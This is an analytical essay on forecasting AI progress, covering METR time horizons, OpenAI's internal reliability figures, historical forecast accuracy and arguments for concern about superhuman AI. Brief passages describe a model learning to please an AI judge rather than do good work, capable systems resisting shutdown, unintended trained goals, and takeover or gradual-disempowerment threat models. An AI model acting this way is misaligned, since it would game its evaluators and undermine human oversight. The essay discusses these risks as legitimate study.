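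For matching models, the ECI implies a horizon 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam gets larger ratios, 111 and 114, for the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. The largest ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, compare the internal figures with the best models of 1 September, for which the ECI implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

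Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. This claim is more important because, at the recent doubling time, a constant 33-fold gap would mean only that the forecast progress arrives about a year and a half late.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two bands, each month's pair of success rates is enough to solve METR's formula for the horizon and the steepness of the curve:

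| Calculated from OpenAI's rates | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The 80% horizon barely grew, which fits the claim that the gap is widening. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's recent trend of 3.6 months and faster than its long-run trend of seven. On these figures, the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

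The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the results, because they lie far outside the two bands. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only six minutes. So the evidence that agents are improving more slowly at real work is weak, and it is much more about how reliably they complete tasks than about how long a task they can sometimes complete.

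### Three objections to the comparison

Naam's essay lists three objections from critics: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some real tasks are impossible.

The smaller ratios depend little on the ECI, because METR's own measurements lead to similar ones. Faisal puts the 50% horizon of models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, or 40 hours. METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons in 2025, and roughly ten times shorter for Claude Opus 4.6. Astra's 80% horizon should therefore be between four and ten hours, which is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes.

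The objection does weaken the case for the larger ratios, 133 and 177, which are probably too high. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but the newest measured horizon, published more than two months later, was only about 40 hours. The conversion from the ECI seems to give longer horizons than METR's tests do.

Anthropic's position doesn't explain the gap either, since the calculation for Astra compares an OpenAI model with work inside OpenAI. Anthropic's agents may still do much better at real work. But Astra had a slightly higher ECI than Claude Fable 5, and it would be strange if models with such similar scores differed 30-fold in practice. Naam calls it irresponsible that Anthropic hasn't published data detailed enough to check. The redacted evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic might not settle the matter even if it were public, since METR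 says that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Impossible tasks are a much better explanation. A researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work, or a repair to something that isn't broken. METR's test tasks are meant to be solvable, so an agent's failures on them are mostly due to its own limitations.

Suppose 15% of the requests at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If β is 0.87, a typical value for METR's tasks, this makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter:

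(16/4)^(1/0.87) ≈ 5

The same impossible tasks shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. If 20% of all the tasks were impossible, no agent, however capable, could reach 80% overall. On these assumptions, a 15% share of impossible tasks would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to about seven, and a 19% share would account for all of it. OpenAI could find out the real share by having skilled people attempt a sample of the same tasks.

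But a constant share of impossible tasks shortens each month's horizon by the same factor, so it can't explain slower growth. The share would have to rise, which might happen if researchers kept delegating more speculative work.

METR's tasks also don't readily explain slow growth. Internal horizons of nine to 16 minutes fall in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, a small gain in ability should quickly raise the 80% horizon to about 30 minutes.

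Naam's comparison is therefore a good warning about the level of AI capability. An agent that METR's graph places at "a work week" can't be expected to do a week of a colleague's work reliably. The comparison is suggestive at best as evidence of a different growth rate, because it covers only a few months and depends on a success level for which the data give imprecise estimates.

Forecasts depend heavily on that rate. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes must double 5.3 times to reach an eight-hour day. That takes 19 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, about three years if it doubles every seven months, and more than eight years at the pace of the 80% horizons calculated from OpenAI's rates.

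### Work that software cannot mark

There is good reason to think that AI will improve more slowly at some kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, something has to score each of the model's many attempts at a problem. A program that takes one second per attempt can score a thousand attempts in about 17 minutes, but an expert who needs an hour for each would take 25 work weeks. Some decisions take even longer to score. For example, it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

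Companies can use a second AI as the judge, but the model may then learn to please the judge instead of doing good work.

The features that make a task easy to train on also make it easy to put in a benchmark. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. Benchmarks are therefore likely to overrepresent the work on which AI improves fastest. How much this overstates progress on real work depends on how well skills transfer between tasks. For example, a model that has learned to find its own mistakes in programs might also find them in a business plan.

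In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is work that METR's own researchers do. Those researchers scored the designs, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can narrowly clear METR's bar without being useful. Faisal gives a harsher assessment, in which no model clears the bar on judgment-heavy work.

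Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and thinks much more research is needed to understand how they do on it.

Models can still do poorly on work that can be scored automatically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A program can measure how much a new technique helps, but each measurement requires a training run, so trial and error is slow and expensive. The test covers only one paper, and the models may do better on others.

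For now, nobody knows how fast AI is improving at work that needs judgment. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

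## What "soon" means in forecasts of superhuman AI

Nobody can tell from a graph when superhuman AI will arrive, but people say it is coming "soon". Some mean that it is only a few years away, others that it will follow shortly after human-level AI, and others that people need to act soon.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said of AGI, "It's soon." He was talking about the date, and meant two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. But he also argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Someone else might expect human-level AI only in 2060 but think superhuman AI would follow within months. MIRI wants governments to act soon, although it says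 the date is unknown.

### Acting without a date

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that nobody knows: "We do not pretend to be able to make hard calls". It later adds, "Without claiming special knowledge on this front, we think humanity should react soon."

The page's model for this is the physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted a warning about nuclear weapons in 1939 that Albert Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt. They wrote that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certain "in the immediate future" and that powerful new bombs were conceivable. They gave no date for a bomb, and Szilard couldn't have known that the first one would be ready in six years. One warning that came true doesn't show how often undated warnings do, but in this case the government clearly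 had good reason to act before anyone knew the date.

Even the people closest to a technology can badly misjudge when it will arrive. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. (MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* and a speech Wilbur gave in 1908 both give the figure as fifty years, but the book's companion page gives it as a thousand.) Forecasts of fusion power have been too early instead, putting it "twenty years away" for about fifty years. MIRI picked these examples to make a point, but they do show that forecasts can be decades too late or too early.

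MIRI would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years, but it would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than twenty years away. MIRI says that no formal method can produce a year, but these expectations fit a simple model in which superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The probability that it hasn't arrived after n years is then 0.9^n. This gives a 19% chance that it arrives within two years, a 41% chance that it arrives within five, and a 12% chance that it takes more than twenty.

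Other yearly chances give very different pictures:

| Chance each year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 26% | 23 years |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 6.6 years |
| 25% | 58% | 94% | 2.4 years |

If superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a student starting a three-year degree will probably finish before it arrives, while someone starting a career will probably see it arrive before they retire. The student could reasonably say it isn't coming soon, and the worker that it is, even though they agree on the odds.

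If the yearly chance of superhuman AI stays at 10%, the date by which it is as likely as not to arrive keeps moving back. After five years without superhuman AI, that date is still 6.6 years away. So a forecaster who says every year that it is the same number of years away isn't necessarily making excuses. Eventually, though, a long wait becomes a reason to think the yearly chance was lower all along.

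The same model shows how acting soon can make sense without a predicted arrival date. Suppose the yearly chance of arrival is 10% and preparation takes five years. If people start now, there is a 41% chance that the technology arrives before they are ready. If they wait five years to start, the chance is 65%. With a yearly chance of 1%, the figures are only 5% and 10%, and other problems might reasonably come first. The urgency therefore depends on the yearly chance, the time needed to prepare and the size of the danger. People who think the yearly chance is negligible can reject the call to act soon, but the lack of a date is not a good reason to reject it.

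### How soon after human level

MIRI is more confident about what follows human-level AI. An earlier version of *The Problem* claimed that AI far outperforms every human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards".

The claim is that once AI can do a task at all, it will very soon do it at a superhuman level. A critic who also takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously objected that this seems false for chess, Go, mathematics, essays, programming, recognizing dogs in pictures and shopping online. It is roughly true for Go if playing "at all" means beating one of the top thousand professionals, but that definition is cherry-picked and Go is an unusual game. The critic asked whether "very soon" meant "within ten years".

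A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbole, and offered some rough dates:

| Task | Programs comparable to people | Programs far better than people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | mid-1960s | mid-2000s | about 40 years |
| Go | 2009 | 2017 | about 8 years |
| Recognizing dogs in pictures | 2012 | about 2017 | about 5 years |

The defender suggested the milder claim that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years. Even this claim doesn't fit chess very well. A program beat the world champion in 1997, but leading grandmasters were still drawing matches against the best programs in 2002 and 2003.

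MIRI's essay now says that AI spent "little or no time" at the level of top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction. Its evidence from Go is that AI took one year to go from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. This is compatible with the defender's eight years, because the two periods start at different levels of play. MIRI also mentions that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human in three days. Those three days were the length of one training run, which came after people had been writing Go programs for decades.

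How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI improves. In chess, a decent amateur has a rating of about 1,500 and a world champion about 2,800. A program that gains 200 points a year would cross those 1,300 points in six and a half years, but one that gains 40 a year, which is roughly how fast chess programs improved, would need more than 32. Professionals' ratings fall in a narrow band near the top, so even a program that improves fairly slowly gets through it quickly.

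The defender also argued that once a machine is accurate enough for a job, it immediately beats people in other ways. In this example, a job requires an error rate below 10% in recognizing dogs, and skilled people manage about 5%. The 2012 program couldn't do that job. The first program that could, two or three years later, was immediately faster and cheaper than any person and never got tired. This is a good point about when employers will prefer machines, but it doesn't show that a machine that has just become good enough will soon be far more *accurate* than people.

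This record shows that "very soon afterwards" is wrong as a general rule, though "within several years" fits the more recent cases. Anyone who expects general AI to go from human-level to superhuman within months therefore needs another reason, such as threshold effects or AI speeding up its own development. The record can't rule that out, since people did the work of improving those chess and Go programs. The difference mattered to the critic because several years with human-level AI would give people a chance to study it and use it for safety research.

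### From a trend to a date

Many forecasts of human-level AI start from a trend. To get a date, the forecaster needs a current level, a target and a doubling time d:

months to target = d · log2(target / current level)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 3.8 doublings away. Reaching it would take 14 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 27 months if it doubles every seven months, which means spring 2027 or spring 2028.

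The latest horizon, for models such as GPT-6 Astra, is about 40 hours. That leaves 2.1 doublings, which take seven months at the faster rate or 14 at the slower one. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the faster rate still gives spring 2027, and the slower one gives autumn 2027. The slower forecast is now about five months earlier because the horizon has grown faster than the slower rate.

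These dates are for a month-long horizon. To turn them into dates for human-level AI, someone has to decide how long a horizon human-level AI would have, and the answer makes a great difference:

| Target for the 50% horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two work weeks (80 hours) | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
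| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |

A reason to choose a low target, according to Cotra, is that large projects consist mostly of smaller pieces, so agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size by dividing it among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly could itself be a two-month task.

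The AI Futures Project has used much higher targets. Its forecasters define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo lowers the 80% horizon needed for this from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That reduction is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he assumes. Along with new data and a faster estimate of the trend, it helped move the forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

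By August the same forecasters were looking for alternatives. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, measured as the speed-up minus one. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that quantity is 0.5. After one doubling they work twice as fast, and after another, three times as fast. But forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder.

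The current level is also in dispute. Naam derives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from the ECI, but finds one of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one work year, the first estimate is 6.2 doublings away and the second is 13.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, those would take 22 months and four years. Both calculations assume that every doubling is equally hard for AI, which Fithian's results show was false for shorter tasks.

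### What the current forecasts are about

Some people say AGI has already arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said so in September 2026 after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

Other forecasts are about different events, which they place in the future. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026).

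| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AGI, with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the thinking that people typically can | About 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
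| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| MIRI | Superintelligence | Two or five years would be no surprise, more than twenty would be |

Hassabis and Legg founded the same company, and their dates look different partly because Legg is forecasting Minimal AGI, an easier milestone than the AGI Hassabis has in mind. One test Hassabis has proposed for AGI is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. An AI could qualify as Minimal AGI long before it passed that test. OpenAI's date is a target the company set itself in 2025, so it comes with no probability. Only MIRI's forecast is plainly about superhuman AI, though the forecast of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything comes close.

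Whether a forecast was right can also depend on the definition. MIRI quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in October 2024 that human-level AI might take a decade and wouldn't come "in the next year or two". If Brockman is right about Astra, that forecast failed a month before the two years were up, but it held if AGI has to pass Hassabis's test.

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is the most detailed and the most sensitive to new evidence. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace human researchers before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. Less than three months later, they all expected it in 2027. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. They take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance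 of an effect that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this and changing their minds. But a forecast that moves by more than a year on one piece of evidence can move back, and this evidence is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, which would make the August forecast look much less wrong. The methods that Lifland and colleagues use to date the replacement of researchers also give different results, with medians or best guesses from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, although they want companies and governments to slow it down.

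### How earlier forecasts did

The predicted dates have mostly moved closer. According to If Anyone Builds It, the community on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked in 2022, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. The early forecasts were unstable, but they weren't necessarily wrong, since the later dates may be too soon.

Forecasts of events that have since happened are better evidence. Superforecasters, people who have done extremely well in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI won gold in July 2025. A single surprise proves little, because even if forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance will happen. But there were other surprises. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers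 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

Todd, too, underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. This was partly because Todd was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and so often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

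Cotra's forecast for 2026 had a similar problem. In January, Cotra, an expert at METR, which makes the measurements, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. That seems to have been too low, since the newest figure is already about a work week, or 40 hours. In March, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours, which now looks too high, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the recent pace. METR has changed its tasks since then, so neither forecast can be compared exactly with the newest figure.

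Many other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls some reasonably compelling arguments that the best horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours, and the record didn't pass eight until the following February.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists several bigger misses. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by the end of 2025, and Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by then. The site also counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, which is debatable, because companies were paying for coding agents that year. Of the five forecasts the site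 had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad came true. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing forecasts, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed.

Todd finds that company leaders predicted advances too early and most other people predicted them too late, which helps reconcile these records. You would have done pretty well, according to Todd, by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

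The accuracy of forecasts also seems to depend on their subject. People mostly underestimated AI on mathematics and benchmarks, whereas the forecasts about radiologists and programmers predicted change too soon. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now, but superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Still, the evidence that forecasters expect progress too late is strongest for tasks that software can score, and superhuman AI would have to be good at much more than those.

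### What people hear in a vague word

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. A State Department official had thought the phrase meant much lower odds, so Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, Kent recounts in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

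Defining the words in advance doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from its reports, they tended to take the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even with the panel's definitions in front of them. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's when the sentence gave the number next to the phrase.

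"Soon" is vaguer still, because it leaves out both the date and the probability. A precise forecast would specify which AI it means, when the clock starts, by what year the AI will arrive, with what probability, and on what assumptions. Lifland and colleagues specify nearly all of this. Hassabis gives a definition, a test and a range of years, but no probability. Without one, we couldn't tell how wrong he was if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029. A forecaster who had given it a 60% chance of arriving by then would have been a little unlucky, while one who had given it 95% would have been badly wrong.

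## The case for concern that assumes no growth rate

People can worry about superhuman AI without forecasting a year or a doubling time. Most versions of the worry come down to four premises:

1. Machines can exceed human ability at most intellectual tasks.
2. Developers are trying to build such machines and will keep improving AI until they succeed.
3. Machines that capable may pursue aims that people did not intend.
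4. Machines that outdo people and pursue such aims would be very dangerous.

If all four premises are true, developers are on course to build something that may be very dangerous. None of the premises includes a rate of growth. MIRI makes this point in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, saying that its arguments require only that AIs keep getting better until they surpass people, and that it "doesn’t matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly."

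### Changing the curve

We can test this by keeping the premises and replacing the exponential with other curves. Suppose that AI is 60 points behind the best people on some scale. If it gains r points every year, it closes a gap of G points in G/r years. The table compares this with less regular kinds of progress (all the numbers are invented):

| Progress | AI catches up after |
|---|---|
| 14 points every year | 4.3 years |
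| 1 point every year | 60 years |
| 14 points in the first year, then a half, a third, a quarter of that and so on | 41 years |
| Nothing for 20 years, then a new method that adds 14 points a year | 24.3 years |
| Nothing for 30 years, then a sudden jump of 60 points | 30 years |
| 14 points in the first year, then each year half the gain of the year before | Never |

The dates differ enormously, but AI catches up in every row except the last. In that row it improves every year but never catches up, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on never adds up to more than 28. So MIRI's argument depends on the words "until they surpass us" as well as on AI continuing to improve.

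Chess programs overtook people through steady growth of this kind.

The row with a 20-year plateau matters most to people who think language models are a dead end. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is one, so researchers may need a new branch of the present technology rather than a fresh start. The essay's list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning, then gaps of seven, five and two years. These shrinking gaps are weak evidence, since anyone listing landmarks will remember more of the recent ones.

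Researchers are already looking for the next method. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, who wants to replace language models with systems that predict a compressed, abstract version of their data instead of each word or pixel. A plateau in language models would probably lead more people to do such work. It might also scare off investors, as happened in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1980s, but research resumed after both.

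Some arguments for concern rely on fast growth. *The Basic Case For Doom* supports its first premise, that people might build superintelligent AI very soon, partly by claiming that AI's research capabilities grow 25-fold a year. If that figure is wrong, "very soon" becomes less likely, but the essay's other premises are unaffected.

### What would block the conclusion

A permanent ceiling on AI capability below human level would make the first premise false. MIRI gives several reasons not to expect one. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but developers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

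Fast switching doesn't make a machine intelligent, as pocket calculators show. But a machine that only equaled the best scientists in ability could still outdo them by working faster or running as thousands of copies. It would also be a strange coincidence if the limit for all machines lay just below the human level. It is more plausible that one particular method has such a limit, in which case getting past it would depend on whether anyone found another method.

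A halt to development would keep the second premise from coming true for as long as the halt lasted. MIRI wants governments to impose one, so its argument is a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes.

The argument also fails if the machines turn out to be safe, and I suspect more people reject it here than anywhere else.

MIRI's argument that superhuman AI would be unsafe starts from how companies build AI. Engineers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it, so it may end up with goals that only resemble the intended ones. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well before junk food existed. Staying switched on also helps a system achieve almost any goal, which gives a capable system a reason to resist shutdown.

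The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce unintended goals, but not that it usually will. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, and developers can test a model and retrain it. MIRI replies that tests on weak systems may not reveal how a much stronger one will behave, and that people may not get a second try.

How worried someone should be depends on how likely each premise is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. Reaching 90% by multiplying the probabilities of four premises, each given the ones before it, requires an average of about 97% per premise. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance gets about 6%, which is much lower but still worrying.

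### Threshold effects

Sudden jumps don't require sudden causes. In a threshold effect, a small further change in some underlying quantity produces a large change in results. MIRI's example is nuclear fission, where each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The neutron multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. A reaction that starts with N neutrons has N · k^n after n generations. With 1,000 neutrons at the start, this gives:

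| k | Neutrons after 500 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | about 145,000 |

Adding a little uranium moves k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, and a reaction that would have died out grows exponentially instead. The growth is exponential once k is above 1, but k can rise to that threshold at any speed.

The mathematician Alan Turing had used nearly the same analogy decades earlier in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He compared most human minds to a pile of uranium below the critical size, because an idea put into them produces less than one idea in reply. A few minds are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but admitted that he was offering a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

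MIRI compares humans with chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has thresholds. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have gone to the moon.

This is a single case, and brain size may not be the main reason for the difference. People had brains of about the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before they built a rocket, so much of the gap must come from knowledge they accumulated and passed on. Language models start with a lot of that knowledge. MIRI accepts that language and science may therefore not be thresholds for AI, but suggests that something else might be, such as better long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

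Size alone doesn't look like a promising candidate. If the unofficial figure for GPT-4 is right, OpenAI's models grew a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is about five fourfold enlargements. They improved a great deal, but there was no jump like the one from chimpanzees to people. The nuclear analogy has a related weakness. Physicists know that the threshold is at k = 1 and can measure how close a reactor is to it, while nobody knows what to measure in an AI.

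MIRI says thresholds don't matter much to its conclusion, but they do affect when people should act, because an AI slightly below a threshold might give little sign of what comes next.

### Worry before there was a trend

People worried about superhuman machines long before 2019, the date of the earliest model on METR's graph. In 1951 Turing asked where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than they do, and said that this danger "can give us anxiety" (quoted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In another passage from that year, he said he expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and eventually "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

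It isn't certain how seriously Turing meant this. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) takes the remarks as irony, since Turing cited Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* and added that the pig or the rat might supersede us too. In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that Turing called the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium. Turing was far from alarmed, but he did discuss the possibility when he had no trend to go on and thought it could be as much as a thousand years away.

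In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they must check beforehand that its purpose is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

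Wiener worried about how fast machines act, not how fast they improve. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time and declined to predict even when they would play master-level chess.

In 1959, six years before Gordon Moore published his observation about the growth of computer chips, the statistician I. J. Good described what he later called an intelligence explosion. In a 1965 paper, Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, according to the quotations collected by organism.earth. He expected progress to accelerate, but he inferred this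 from what such a machine could do, not from a growth trend.

MIRI did not base its concern about superhuman AI on a growth trend when it was still called the Singularity Institute. It wrote that it didn't know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that AI was probably a software problem that needed new insight rather than faster hardware.

### Worry about a method nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks language models will not come close to superintelligence on their current trend. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can, and Byrnes expects researchers to find it by working out how the brain's cortex learns.

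Byrnes worries more than most researchers as a result. The new method might need only one gaming graphics card to train a human-level AI. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, which a team of 30 could finish in a year. People would not see this coming by watching companies' spending on data centers or METR's graph. Byrnes guesses that it will happen in five to 25 years, "but who knows really".

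The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the method would need little research and computing power. Byrnes bases the hardware estimate largely on opinions about what the brain computes, and concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise huge profits. The essay lists only a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

Even so, Byrnes's position is a counterexample to the idea that concern about superhuman AI depends on the trend in AI capability, because he would have almost as much reason to worry if language models stopped improving tomorrow.

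### Losing influence slowly

Other researchers fear a danger that doesn't require a jump in AI capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Workers receive around 60% of US economic output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

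If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens less. The companies that gain can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Eventually people may be unable to get enough resources to meet even their basic needs.

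This can happen at a constant rate. If the workers' share of output fell by one percentage point a year, it would go from 60% to nothing in 60 years. The argument also replaces the third premise. Competition between companies and between states causes the harm even if every AI does what its owner wants, so no AI has to plot against anyone. But AI still has to become better than people at nearly everything, so this argument too would fail if AI capability permanently stayed well below human level.

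Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress and a society that moves toward catastrophe without resisting. They include feedback that makes the damage worse but omit feedback that slows it, such as protest movements or political conflict over AI. Jedlička thinks the conflict might come early, because people will react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done.

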